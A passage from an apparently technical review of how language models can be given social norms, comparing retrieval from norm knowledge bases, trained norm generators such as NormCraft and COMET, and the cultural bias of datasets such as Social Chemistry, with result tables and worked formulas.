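One partial solution is to record how strict each norm is. For CultureForest, three language models judged whether breaking a norm is ever acceptable. The ban on pork in Muslim communities is strict, while the Chinese custom of eating with chopsticks is flexible, since people may use a fork in a steakhouse. These labels could settle a conflict between a strict norm and a flexible one, but not between two strict ones. Recording which norm takes priority in each pair is not realistic. Social Chemistry's 260,000 distinct rules form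 about 34 billion pairs, and although most of those would never conflict, the right priority for the rest can change with the situation.

Norms can also conflict with the user's goals. In *NormAct* (2026), giving a model a specific written rule raised the share of tasks it completed without breaking a norm from 19.5% to 59.6%, though it achieved slightly fewer goals. James's employer can settle his case in advance by writing that the ban on hot food at desks applies even when a deadline is near. If the entry is only "no hot food at desks", the assistant still has to decide how much weight to give the deadline.

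## Retrieving norms from a knowledge base

A working system has to search thousands of entries for the few that are useful, using only what it knows about the situation. Experiments that supply the right norm skip this step. In *NormAct*, adding retrieved NormBank entries to the prompt improved results only about 6% as much as stating the rule outright. Other experiments report larger gains, mostly with older models and with entries that closely resembled the test questions.

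### From a request to a prompt

Suppose James writes to his assistant, "Order me a lamb curry for 12:30. I'll eat at my desk so I can finish the project." The assistant can search a norm knowledge base that contains the rule "It's rude to eat strong-smelling food in a shared office". Finding and using that rule takes several steps, and each can fail.

The program first forms a query. It could use James's message as it stands, but the message doesn't mention smells, colleagues or an open-plan office. The relevant norm is often about something other than what the person asks for. The program in *NormAct* combines the instruction with the visible objects and the location, which helps only a little. In one task, the instruction is to clean a dirty floor with a mop, and the norm is to put the mop back afterwards. The instruction doesn't mention putting things back, so the search is likely to return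 entries about mopping.

The program then turns the query and every entry into embeddings and compares them, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(q, e) = (v<sub>q</sub> · v<sub>e</sub>) / (‖v<sub>q</sub>‖ ‖v<sub>e</sub>‖)

Here v<sub>q</sub> and v<sub>e</sub> are the embeddings of the query and the entry. Texts on the same topic tend to score high. For James, an entry such as "You should tip the person who delivers your food" might well score higher than the one about smells.

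Retrieval is harder for norms than for facts, as Han, Yeom and Kim (2026) explain in *IREA*. A factual question usually shares names with the passage that answers it. A story about a rude act may never use the word "rude", and the matching rule leaves out the story's details. Han and colleagues tested retrieval on 1,466 stories from Scruples, a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, each paired with a rule written by a language model. A plain embedding search ranked the right rule first for 21% of the stories and in the top ten for 49%.

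A language model then restated every story and rule as a situation and a behavior, such as having a disrespectful friend and keeping away from that friend. This raised the figures to 35% and 66%. Restating only the stories worked nearly as well, at 31% and 65%, while restating only the rules did slightly worse than the plain search.

Restating a story can also lose its point. In one example, a man ends a relationship after years in which his girlfriend never trusted him. Their final argument is about a photo on her phone. The right rule is to leave a partner who consistently refuses to trust you. The restated story kept the photo, and the search returned a rule about respecting a partner's trust, with intimate photos of an ex as an example of a violation. The story and the rule share the words "photo", "trust" and "relationship", but the rule applies to someone who has betrayed a partner.

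Many systems then reorder the best candidates with a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and an entry together. The program in *NormAct* reranks 500 candidates and keeps five. A reranker can't recover an entry that the first search missed, and a high rank doesn't guarantee relevance. *The Distracting Effect* (2025), which concerns factual questions, reports that irrelevant passages are more likely to mislead a model when they rank highly. Retrieved norms can also mislead a model. In another of Han and colleagues' stories, the narrator secretly reads a girlfriend's messages to her ex. The search returned a rule about leaving a partner who repeatedly violates your privacy. The rule fits the topic, but the narrator is the one violating someone's privacy. With that rule in the prompt, the model judged the narrator to be in the right.

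A program that always keeps the top five entries will return five even when none applies, so some systems add a relevance filter. Such a filter can remove a lot. In an image-caption test by Jayaweera and colleagues, only 44% of Llama-3.1-70B's statements and 64% of gpt-oss-120b's scored at least 9 out of 10 for helpfulness, as rated by a model that had seen the correct answers. A filter in actual use would not have those answers, and the models that Singh and colleagues tested accepted about one in six irrelevant rules.

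Finally, the program adds the surviving entries to the prompt, which suggests that they apply. In the same image-caption test, adding a common-sense statement to every prompt cut Llama's accuracy from 57% to 32% on pairs of sentences that neither supported nor contradicted each other. A model can also answer wrongly when given the right rule. In one of Han and colleagues' stories, a narrator tells a partner that it is too soon to marry. The search found the matching rule, which advises taking time before major commitments, but the model still judged the narrator to be in the wrong.

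### Six ways to prompt a planner

*NormAct* tests whether a model follows unstated norms while pursuing an ordinary goal. The model controls a figure in a simulated environment and sees a first-person picture in which every usable object has a number. It receives a task, such as going to a trash bin across the road, and plans a series of actions from a fixed list. There are 550 scenes, 50 for each of 11 kinds of task. In every scene, the figure can reach the goal with or without breaking the norm.

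The researchers score the goal and the norm separately, based only on the figure's actions. A model gets no credit for the norm if its figure crosses outside the crosswalk, even if its output explains that crosswalks are important and the figure reaches the bin.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted all the scenes. When the prompt included no norms, they achieved the goal in 67.4% of the 1,650 trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In 779 trials, they achieved the goal and broke the norm. None of the three ever put the mop back or washed the dishes they had used. When the prompt included the specific rule, overall compliance rose to 63.8%, with 50.0% for putting the mop back and 42.7% for washing the dishes.

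Only Gemini 3 Pro took the test under all six conditions. The last column of the table shows how much of the possible gain in norm compliance each condition recovered:

recovered share = (condition − no cue) / (specific rule − no cue)

| Condition | Addition to the prompt, with the road-crossing task as the example | Goal achieved | Norm followed | Both | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
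| No cue | Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Retrieved norms | Five NormBank entries | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% | 6% |
| Category | A reminder to follow traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 45% |
| Generated cue | A small model's account of the scene and its norm | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% | 59% |
| Scene description | A note that there is a marked crossing | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% | 93% |
| Specific rule | An instruction to use the crosswalk | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% | 100% |

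For retrieval, the calculation is (24.5 − 21.6) / (70.4 − 21.6) = 2.9 / 48.8, or about 6%. The 2.9-point difference amounts to 16 of the 550 scenes, and each scene ran only once, so the difference may be partly or entirely due to chance.

The retrieved entries seem to have helped more with the goal, which Gemini achieved more often with them than under any other condition. This may be because the query consists largely of the goal, so the search returns entries about how people normally do that task.

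### Noticing and knowing

These results suggest that Gemini had already learned most of the norms. The scene description doesn't state a rule, yet it recovered almost the whole gain, so Gemini must have supplied the rule itself once the description identified the part of the scene that mattered. The reminder to follow traffic rules contains even less information, and it recovered seven times as much of the gain as the NormBank entries did. Gemini mostly failed to recognize that something in view was relevant to its task. A general rule from a knowledge base doesn't help with that unless it happens to be the right one.

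Models can perceive a scene correctly and still reason wrongly about its norms. In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on first-person videos and reviewed the models' reasoning on 100 tasks. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene.

The hint about local norms that Winiarek and colleagues added to their group chats greatly helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemma 3-27B and Llama 3.3-70B by only 8 to 11 points.

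The 93% figure probably overstates how much of the problem is noticing. The people who wrote the scene descriptions knew the norm, and the facts they chose to mention revealed part of the answer. In a task about a ball in a friend's bedroom, the description even includes an instruction for the model to consider whether it should enter.

The norm score can also reward doing too little. In a task about a friend's belongings, a figure that takes nothing has followed the norm, even if it never asks for the drink it wants. If we count only the trials that satisfied both the goal and the norm, the scene description recovers 77% of the possible gain, the generated cue 66% and retrieval 9%. The scene description is still far ahead of retrieval, but it looks less like a complete solution.

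The generated cue comes from NormPredictor, a vision model with 2 billion weights that the researchers fine-tuned on 1,100 synthetic pictures. For each picture, GPT-5.4 was given the norm and wrote two sentences describing the scene and stating the norm. In the test, NormPredictor was given the scene and the goal but not the norm, and one of the researchers judged that 67.3% of its cues identified the right norm. When NormPredictor was given only the goal, without the picture, Gemini satisfied both goal and norm in 15.8% of scenes, fewer than with no cue.

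NormPredictor beat retrieval by 26 points on norm compliance, but it had an easier choice to make. Its training pictures covered the same 11 kinds of task as the test, so it had only 11 norms to choose from, while retrieval had to choose from more than 150,000 entries. Correct cues also didn't always lead Gemini to satisfy both the goal and the norm. In the bedroom task, 94% of the cues identified the right norm, but Gemini satisfied both in only 16% of the scenes.

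The retrieval test's main weakness is that nobody checked whether the five retrieved entries were relevant. NormBank may not contain a norm about returning mops, the search may have missed it, or Gemini may not have followed it. The first problem would call for adding entries, the second for improving the search, and the third for changing the prompt. To tell them apart, researchers could label the relevance of the entries retrieved for each scene and compare how often Gemini complied with and without the right norm among them.

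The test also used a single planner and short, synthetic scenes. The result is good evidence against giving a strong model the top five NormBank entries without a filter, but much weaker evidence against norm retrieval in general.

### Where retrieval has helped

*EgoNormia* contains 1,853 questions about short first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. The model has to choose the best of five next actions, choose the best justification for it, and mark every action that would be sensible. For their retrieval test, Rezaei and colleagues had a model describe each scene and indexed half of the questions by these descriptions. For each question in the other half, they found the five most similar scenes and added the correct actions from those scenes to GPT-4o's prompt. As a control, they also tried random retrieval.

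| Examples in GPT-4o's prompt | Best action | Best justification | Both right | Sensible actions (overlap with people's choices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 45.1% | 39.8% | 59.6% |
| Random retrieval | 51.0% | 45.7% | 41.3% | 52.6% |
| Five most similar scenes | 54.5% | 52.6% | 49.2% | 56.2% |

Retrieving similar scenes raised the share of questions with both parts right by 9.4 points, while retrieving random scenes raised it by only 1.5. For the choice of action alone, similar scenes added 9.6 points and random ones added 6.1, so much of that gain may come from seeing what a correct answer looks like. But retrieval made GPT-4o worse at identifying all the sensible actions.

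This test favors retrieval because the entries are the correct answers to similar questions, and the same process produced both the entries and the test. The 1,853 questions come from 1,077 videos, and Rezaei and colleagues describe splitting them by question, so some test questions may share a video with an indexed one. On 11 clips of robot assistants from another source, retrieval raised GPT-4o's fully correct answers from one to five, which is encouraging, but the clips are too few to show much. On the main test, switching to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 53.7% right without retrieval, would also have helped more than adding retrieval.

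An earlier system, described in *Align on the Fly* (2023), had a similar advantage. It searched 957,778 rules, more than 99% of them Chinese laws and regulations. The collection also included 1,000 rules that GPT-4 had derived from NormBank entries, and one of the five test sets consisted of 2,000 other NormBank entries. The paper reports that retrieval improved most of the 15 models tested. Many of the questions were about law, and for those the retrieved text may contain the answer.

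Han and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how closely the entries need to match. In their main experiment, the index contained a rule written for each test story. They then replaced it with 2,000 rules from a separate set of Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. The models had to judge whether the person in each story had acted rightly. "Restated" in the table is the search that restates stories and rules as situations and behaviors.

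| Rules in the prompt | Qwen-2.5-7B, rules written for the stories | Qwen-2.5-7B, separate rules | GPT-4o-mini, rules written for the stories | GPT-4o-mini, separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 57.8% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| One, plain search | 63.8% | 59.4% | 68.6% | 66.3% |
| One, restated | 67.9% | 62.9% | 71.8% | 66.4% |
| Five, plain search | 68.1% | 62.6% | 74.7% | 70.4% |
| Five, restated | 71.0% | 65.4% | 78.0% | 71.4% |
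| The matching rule | 79.0% | – | 86.2% | – |

With five rules from the better search, GPT-4o-mini recovered 47% of the possible gain when the index contained a rule for each story, but only about 4% with the separate rules, which is close to Gemini 3 Pro's 6% in *NormAct*. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much weaker model on these stories, recovered 62% in the first case and 36% in the second.

The figures for a single rule also give a rough estimate of the harm that a wrong rule does. Let h be the share of stories for which the search ranks the right rule first, S the accuracy with the right rule, and W the accuracy with a wrong one. If the stories where the search succeeds are no easier than the rest, accuracy with retrieval is

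R = hS + (1 − h)W

For GPT-4o-mini and the plain search, h is 0.21, S is 86.2% and R is 68.6%, so W is about 64%, and the better search gives the same value. A wrong rule lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 7 points compared with no rule, so the search had to rank the right rule first about 31% of the time to match the unaided score. For Qwen-2.5-7B, W is between 60% and 62%, which is above its unaided score. Some of these "wrong" rules were probably good advice that wasn't the designated match, and approximate advice is more useful to a weaker model.

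The same equation shows when a relevance filter is worth using. A perfect filter would remove every wrong rule and let the model answer those stories unaided, replacing W with the unaided score. With a single rule, this would add 4 to 5 points for GPT-4o-mini but slightly lower the score for Qwen-2.5-7B. Filtering therefore matters more as models improve, because a strong model loses more from a misleading rule and gains less from a correct one.

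Retrieved norms do not always help a weak model, though: Zhang and colleagues found that they lowered the scores of a model with only 4 billion weights. These experiments differ in task and collection as well as in model. A fair test of model size would use the same search and questions with models ranging from small to the current best.

James's employer has an easier problem than the researchers did. Its rules are about its own offices, and it can write them in the words that employees use, such as "ordering hot food to your desk". If there are only 40 rules, every prompt can include all of them and the assistant doesn't need a search, though it still has to recognize which rule applies to the curry.

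## Training models to write norms

A search can only return existing entries, so it fails when nothing in the collection fits the situation. Developers can instead train a model on the collection, either to give verdicts, as Delphi does, or to generate norms. A norm generator will always produce a norm about James's curry, but that norm may be wrong.

### Learning to complete triples

The method began with everyday knowledge, not norms. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, trained a language model on triples from ATOMIC and ConceptNet. The model receives the first two parts of a triple and learns to produce the third. Given "PersonX goes to the mall" and the relation xIntent, for example, it should write "to buy clothes". Training minimizes the loss

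L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub><t</sub>)

The sum covers only the words of the third part, and x<sub><t</sub> stands for everything before word t, including the event and the relation. If the model gives "to", "buy" and "clothes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the loss is −ln(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3), or about 2.2. The loss would be 0 if the model gave each of these words a probability of 1.

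People accepted 77.5% of COMET's first-choice answers about ATOMIC events that were not in its training data, compared with 86.2% of ATOMIC's own entries. Some of this knowledge came from pretraining. The ConceptNet training data had only one triple about mangoes, which said they are used for salsa, but COMET correctly generated that a mango is a fruit, while a version without pretraining generated that it is a spice. A pretrained model fine-tuned on a tenth of the ATOMIC triples overlapped with human answers nearly as much as a model trained on all of them without pretraining.

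### A small trained model against GPT-3

In 2020, Hwang and colleagues trained two models on ATOMIC 2020 in the same way and compared them with GPT-3, then the largest language model. People rated the models' answers about events outside the training data.

| Model | Weights | Preparation | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | None | 36.6% |
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | Training on ATOMIC 2020 | 72.5% |
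| GPT-3 | 175 billion | A few examples in the prompt | 73.0% |
| BART | 0.4 billion | Training on ATOMIC 2020 | 84.5% |

Hwang and colleagues argue that no hand-built graph will cover every situation, so researchers should judge a graph by what a model learns from it. Builders should therefore focus on knowledge that language models cannot already express. For HinderedBy, the relation for obstacles, GPT2-XL gave a plausible answer for only 1.3% of triples without training on the graph, while BART trained on the graph did so for 85%.

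The entries also have to be accurate. TransOMCS is a graph of 18 million triples that a program extracted from web text. It is much larger than ATOMIC 2020, but people accepted only 42% of its triples, and training GPT2-XL on it did not improve the model's answers.

Hwang and colleagues also consider the possibility that training on the graph mainly taught the models how to express what they had already learned. The test events were not in the training data, so the models must have learned about them in pretraining. The table fits this explanation, because a few examples helped GPT-3 as much as a graph of over a million triples helped GPT2-XL. If a graph mostly teaches a format, a stronger model should need far fewer entries.

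A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, Estecha-Garitagoitia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 continue conversations to match particular ATOMIC relations. When they added examples from COMET to the prompt, GPT-3.5 as evaluator identified the intended relation 19% of the time, compared with 20% without the examples. COMET's examples made no visible difference, though this tests only whether the relation is recognizable, not whether the content is true.

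### When GPT-3 wrote the graph

The next step was to have a model write the graph as well. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) showed GPT-3 sample events from ATOMIC 2020 and had it write 165,000 new ones. A smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten answers per event for each of seven relations, such as what a person needs to do first and how the person feels afterwards. After duplicates were removed, the graph had 6.5 million triples. It cost an estimated $6,000, compared with about $40,000 for the much smaller human-written equivalent.

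People accepted fewer of GPT-3's triples than of the human-written ones, so West and colleagues added a filter, which they call a critic. They collected human judgments of 10,000 triples and trained a small model to predict whether a person would accept a given triple. In their notation, the filtered source is

P(x) ∝ P<sub>GPT-3</sub>(x) × A(x)

where A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts triple x and 0 if it does not. Raising the critic's threshold makes the graph smaller but more accurate. The last column of the table shows how often people accepted answers from GPT2-XL after training on each graph.

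| Graph | Triples | Triples accepted | Answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020, same seven relations | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3, no filter | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3, moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

With the strict filter, the machine-written graph was four times as large as the human-written one and more accurate. The small model trained on it also did better than GPT-3 itself, which scored 73.3% on the same test. The filter raised the share of distinct triples from 68% to 80%, so it did not simply keep the safest, most repetitive entries.

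This greatly weakened the case for paying people to write hundreds of thousands of entries. West and colleagues propose that people judge a sample of a model's entries instead. Their method still needed people to write some entries, though only a few hundred, because its prompts drew on 100 hand-picked ATOMIC 2020 events and included ten human-written examples for each relation. They therefore go too far in describing it as needing no human-written knowledge.

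The method may not work as well for norms. All seven relations concern causes, effects and impressions, which almost anyone can judge. The filter caught errors such as a man who cannot find his shirt and, as a result, is wearing it. Far fewer people can judge a statement about how to greet a cousin at an engagement party in Kabul. The filter also only removes entries, so it could not add a custom that GPT-3 never wrote about. Researchers have since had models write graphs of cultural knowledge, where both problems are more serious.

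### NormCraft's 610 norms

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published NormCraft, a norm generator that they trained on 610 one-sentence norms from 124 countries and regions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write short scenes for these norms from three views:

- **Prospective:** nobody has acted yet.
- **Adherence:** someone follows the norm.
- **Violation:** someone breaks it.

One Egyptian norm is to leave a little food on the plate. In a scene, a guest might be nearing the end of a meal, leaving the last few bites, or finishing everything. The generator should write the same norm in all three cases, so it has to learn that what people do in a scene is not always what others expect of them.

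Of the 610 norms, 340 had scenes from all three views and 270 had only a violation, which makes 1,290 examples. For most violations, the target text also explains how the behavior conflicts with the norm and includes the reason for the norm if the source gives one.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model with 9 billion weights. As with COMET, only the words of the target counted toward the loss. Training took 37 minutes on a single graphics processor. In use, the generator G reads a user's request x and writes up to three norms n. A second model R, the responder, then writes the answer y:

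n = G(x), y = R(x, n)

The main responder is Qwen3.5-4B, whose weights never change. The same generator can therefore guide other models without further training.

Zhang and colleagues used three sets of questions to test the system:

- **SafeWorld.** Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWorld*, wrote requests in which a local norm matters but the user may not know it. A user might want help choosing a green hat for a friend in China, for instance, where such a gift is offensive. Zhang and colleagues used 483 of these requests.
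- **CultureBank.** These 1,885 questions ask for advice about customs, and the reference answers come from TikTok and Reddit posts.
- **SOCIAL.** Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, collected multiple-choice questions from an American schoolwork website. The 2,315 that Zhang and colleagues used are for kindergarten to eighth grade and cover law, history, economics and geography as well as culture. GPT-3.5 got 91.9% of them right, so they are a weak test of everyday norms.

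GPT-5.6 Luna judged the answers to the first two sets. Zhang and colleagues define "coverage" as the share of answers with at least one statement that matches the reference norm, and "faithfulness" as the average share of an answer's norm statements that match that norm. Neither metric measures how much of the world a knowledge base covers or whether a norm affected the output.

### Where the gain comes from

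The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's results with different kinds of help.

| Help for the responder | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness | SOCIAL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% | 81.3% | 17.2% | 94.0% |
| Training norms, word search | 50.9% | 30.8% | 45.3% | 13.5% | 93.9% |
| Training norms, embedding search | 49.1% | 27.8% | 50.1% | 15.4% | 93.8% |
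| Untrained generator | 72.7% | 43.4% | 67.7% | 18.6% | 94.6% |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% | 74.9% | 23.7% | 94.8% |
| Trained generator | 76.8% | 53.2% | 81.6% | 28.1% | 97.7% |

The trained generator raised SafeWorld coverage by 24.4 points. The untrained generator provided 20.3 of those points, three examples in its prompt added 1.4, and training added 2.7. So 83% of the gain came without a norm base. Training and examples mattered more for faithfulness, where the untrained generator provided 11.7 points of the 21.5-point gain.

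The gain did not depend on a larger model either. When an untrained Qwen3.5-4B wrote its own norms in one step and answered in the next, its coverage rose from 52.4% to 75.4%. With general step-by-step reasoning, the same model reached only 57.6%. Qwen3.5-4B had evidently learned most of these norms but left them out of its answers until a prompt asked for them. Gemini 3 Pro had a similar problem in *NormAct*.

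The size of the gain partly reflects the test. An answer gets no credit for coverage unless it mentions the norm, even if its advice is compatible with the norm. For the largest group of SafeWorld requests, the generator's instructions also included a question about which norm the described conduct violates, which reveals that there is a violation. In another 76 requests, the user is already following the norm. Yin and colleagues did not score coverage for such requests, because a good answer can simply help the user, but Zhang and colleagues did.

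Retrieval did poorly, although it used the same norms as the training. For each request, it returned three of 2,016 statements taken from the training examples. On SafeWorld the responder did slightly worse with the retrieved norms than without help. On CultureBank its coverage fell by more than 30 points, presumably because irrelevant norms led its answers off topic. Retrieved norms also lowered the untrained generator's SafeWorld coverage, from 72.7% to between 66% and 68%.

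This is weak evidence against retrieval in general, because the collection has only 610 norms for 124 countries and regions, or about five per place, and probably lacked the relevant norm for most requests. Since the norms were of little use as a reference, they probably helped train the generator mainly by showing how to state a norm clearly and limit it to the right place and situation.

On CultureBank, training raised the generator's coverage from 67.7% to 81.6%, but that only brought the responder back to its unaided level. CultureBank's questions ask about customs directly, so an unaided model already talks about them. Part of the improvement may also come from formatting, because an answer scored zero on CultureBank if the generator's output did not have the required format. On the other two sets, the responder answered without help when this happened. The rise in faithfulness from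 17.2% to 28.1% is better evidence that the norms themselves were useful.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the responder directly on the same scenes, paired with model answers. The fine-tuned responder reached 58.8% coverage on SafeWorld and had the highest faithfulness on CultureBank, at 34.9%. But its accuracy on SOCIAL fell to 83.5%, mostly because it no longer answered in the multiple-choice format, a problem that using a separate generator avoids.

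A stronger model can replace the training, at least for coverage. When Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as the generator without training it on the norms, the responder's SafeWorld coverage rose to 84.3%. The trained 9B generator scored higher than Opus on faithfulness (53.2% to 49.4%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly matched it at 53.0%.

Human raters found no advantage from training the generator. Two people scored answers to 50 SafeWorld requests without knowing which system had produced them. They rated coverage at 51% for the unaided responder, 73% with the trained generator, and 75% with the untrained generator and three examples. Faithfulness was 27.5%, 45.8% and 47.6%, respectively. The trained generator clearly improved coverage over the unaided responder, by 22 points (95% interval 9 to 35). Its 2-point coverage deficit against the untrained generator could easily be chance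 (95% interval −14 to 10).

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, the untrained generator also did better on these 50 requests, by 10 points, although the trained one did better by 2.7 points on the full set. The human result is therefore probably due more to the sample than to a difference between human and model judgment. A sample of 50 is too small to rule out a modest benefit from training, but three examples may work nearly as well as 1,290.

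### Results by model size

The trained generator improved SafeWorld coverage for all 14 responders that Zhang and colleagues tested, and generally helped small models most. In the Qwen3.5 family, coverage rose by 36.4 points for the 0.8B model and 13.5 for the 27B model. With the generator, the 0.8B model reached 65.6%, about the same as the 27B model without it. On SOCIAL, the 0.8B model rose from 67.9% to 84.1%, while the 27B model fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. None of the responders had more than 27 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence of what a generator would add to a leading model.

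Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of the generator while keeping Qwen3.5-4B as the responder. The table shows the SafeWorld results.

| Generator | Coverage, untrained | Coverage, trained | Faithfulness, untrained | Faithfulness, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 63.1% | 63.1% | 37.4% | 41.2% |
| 2B | 66.0% | 66.5% | 40.7% | 47.4% |
| 4B | 75.4% | 73.1% | 47.3% | 52.0% |
| 9B | 72.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 53.2% |
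| 27B | 80.5% | 78.1% | 52.1% | 55.0% |

Coverage clearly rose with training only for the 9B generator, which most of the paper's comparisons use. Across the five sizes, the average change in coverage was almost zero, but faithfulness rose at every size, by 5.6 points on average. Training therefore seems to have made the generators' norms more precise but no more likely to include the right one.

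Training also did not help much with norms unlike those in the training data. Zhang and colleagues had the 9B generator write the norm behind each of 1,000 narratives from Moral Stories, and GPT-5.6 Luna rated from 0 to 1 how well each norm matched the original. The trained generator averaged 0.83, compared with 0.80 without training and 0.85 with three examples in the prompt.

### Norms that models write for each other

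Several language models had already processed NormCraft's 610 norms. About 40% of the training examples come from NormAd, for which Rao and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo rewrite norms from the Cultural Atlas and GPT-4 filter the results. The rest come from a collection based on Wikipedia. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), a study of conflicts between norms and personal preferences, then used a language model to condense both sources into short statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned those statements into scenes and target norms, which became the training data for Qwen3.5-9B.

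People checked only parts of this chain. Crowdworkers from the United States, Mexico and India reviewed 300 NormAd items about 75 countries and endorsed 84% of the points they checked. They compared the rules with the Cultural Atlas, so they could catch GPT-4-turbo's mistakes but not the Atlas's. Borah and colleagues asked four people whether the scenes were clear and the preferences plausible, but not whether the norms were true. The automated review for NormCraft compared each target with its original statement, so it would not have caught a false statement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a review can miss shared cultural assumptions, because the same family of models wrote and checked the examples.

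The SafeWorld test is circular too. Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo for 100 cultural and legal guidelines for each of the 50 most populous countries, and later for more specific ones about regions and ethnic groups. Models with web search checked the guidelines, and human annotators then validated them. A high score on SafeWorld therefore means that a model agrees with norms that GPT-4-turbo wrote and the annotators accepted.

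Scoring a generator against reference norms can reward shared mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 100 reference norms are wrong and that a generator has learned the same 10 errors. It would score 100%, while a local resident who knew the real customs would score 90%. The risk is realistic because different models made similar errors about American norms. Human annotators can remove some mistakes, but they cannot easily spot customs missing from GPT-4-turbo's output.

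The circularity matters less if developers only want a model to mention norms it has already learned, because examples from another model should work well enough. NormPredictor, which was trained on GPT-5.4's examples to write cues, helped Gemini 3 Pro in this way. To correct a model or teach it something new, developers need information from outside the models. West and colleagues' filter improved GPT-3's graph because it was trained on 10,000 human judgments.

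CultureBank is a more independent test than SafeWorld because its reference answers come from people's online posts. On CultureBank, the trained generator beat the untrained one given three examples by 6.7 points on coverage and 4.4 on faithfulness. These results are the best evidence for training on the norms, but formatting errors may explain part of the difference, and Claude models rather than people chose which questions to include.

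## Whose norms are covered, and how far

A norm collection can improve a model's answers about a group of people only where it contains norms that the model gets wrong. As an invented example, suppose a model errs on 10% of questions about American offices and 40% of questions about Bangladeshi ones, while a collection has the right entry for 60% of the American questions and 5% of the Bangladeshi ones. If the model's errors and the collection's gaps are unrelated, the collection can correct at most 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of the answers about American offices and 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of those about Bangladeshi ones. The collection can therefore correct a larger share of the answers about American offices, even though the model makes more errors about Bangladeshi ones.

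### The people behind Social Chemistry

The Reddit posts, advice columns and short stories behind Social Chemistry 101 are all in English. One rule from Dear Abby is that living with a roommate of the opposite sex is fine if the two are just friends. Many American readers would agree, but families in many other countries would not, and the rule doesn't mention a country.

The public version of the collection has no information about the workers. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* reports information from the collection's creators about the 100 people who labeled a special subset of 400 rules. All of them lived in the United States, and 83 gave White as their only race. Two were Black, two were Asian and three were Hispanic. Sixty-two had a bachelor's degree, and only 11 were 50 or older. These 100 people may differ from the 137 workers who wrote the rules, but they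 are the best available guide to who did this kind of work.

They also agreed no better than chance when they estimated, in five bands, what share of people would accept a rule (agreement was −0.03, where 0 is chance). That figure may be so low partly because many rules fall into the same one or two bands, which leaves little variation for measuring agreement. Even so, it suggests that the single estimate attached to most rules is weak evidence of how widely people share a norm.

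### Whose judgments the labels match

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared Social Chemistry's labels with the views of people around the world. They picked 300 situations, partly for signs that people might disagree about them, and posted them on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in studies to learn about themselves. There, 612 people gave 11,294 ratings of how acceptable the actions were. Some groups differed noticeably. For example, women on average rated "telling a woman what to do" as "it's bad", while men rated it as "it's okay".

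Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each situation, then correlated those averages with the original labels and with the verdicts of GPT-4 and Delphi, the moral-judgment model whose training data includes Social Chemistry. The table groups people by the country where they had lived longest, and then by native language.

| Group | Ratings | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
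| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
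| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other native languages | 2,157 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the collection and the models match Western, White, college-educated and younger people best. The ranking is less certain than it looks because some groups supplied far more ratings than others. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per situation, and Latin America supplied fewer than one. An average based on one rating is noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even when the group's real views match the labels well.

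A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If α measures the agreement between individual raters, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

and the measured correlation rises with the square root of the reliability. In English-speaking countries α was 0.51, so the reliability is 0.97 with 28 ratings per situation and 0.51 with one. With one rating per situation, these same people would have had a correlation of about 0.76 × √(0.51 / 0.97) = 0.55 instead of 0.76. That is about the figure for African and Islamic countries, and it accounts for most of the gap with Latin America. By the same calculation, sample size alone could explain why Black participants had a lower correlation than White participants (0.61 and 0.73).

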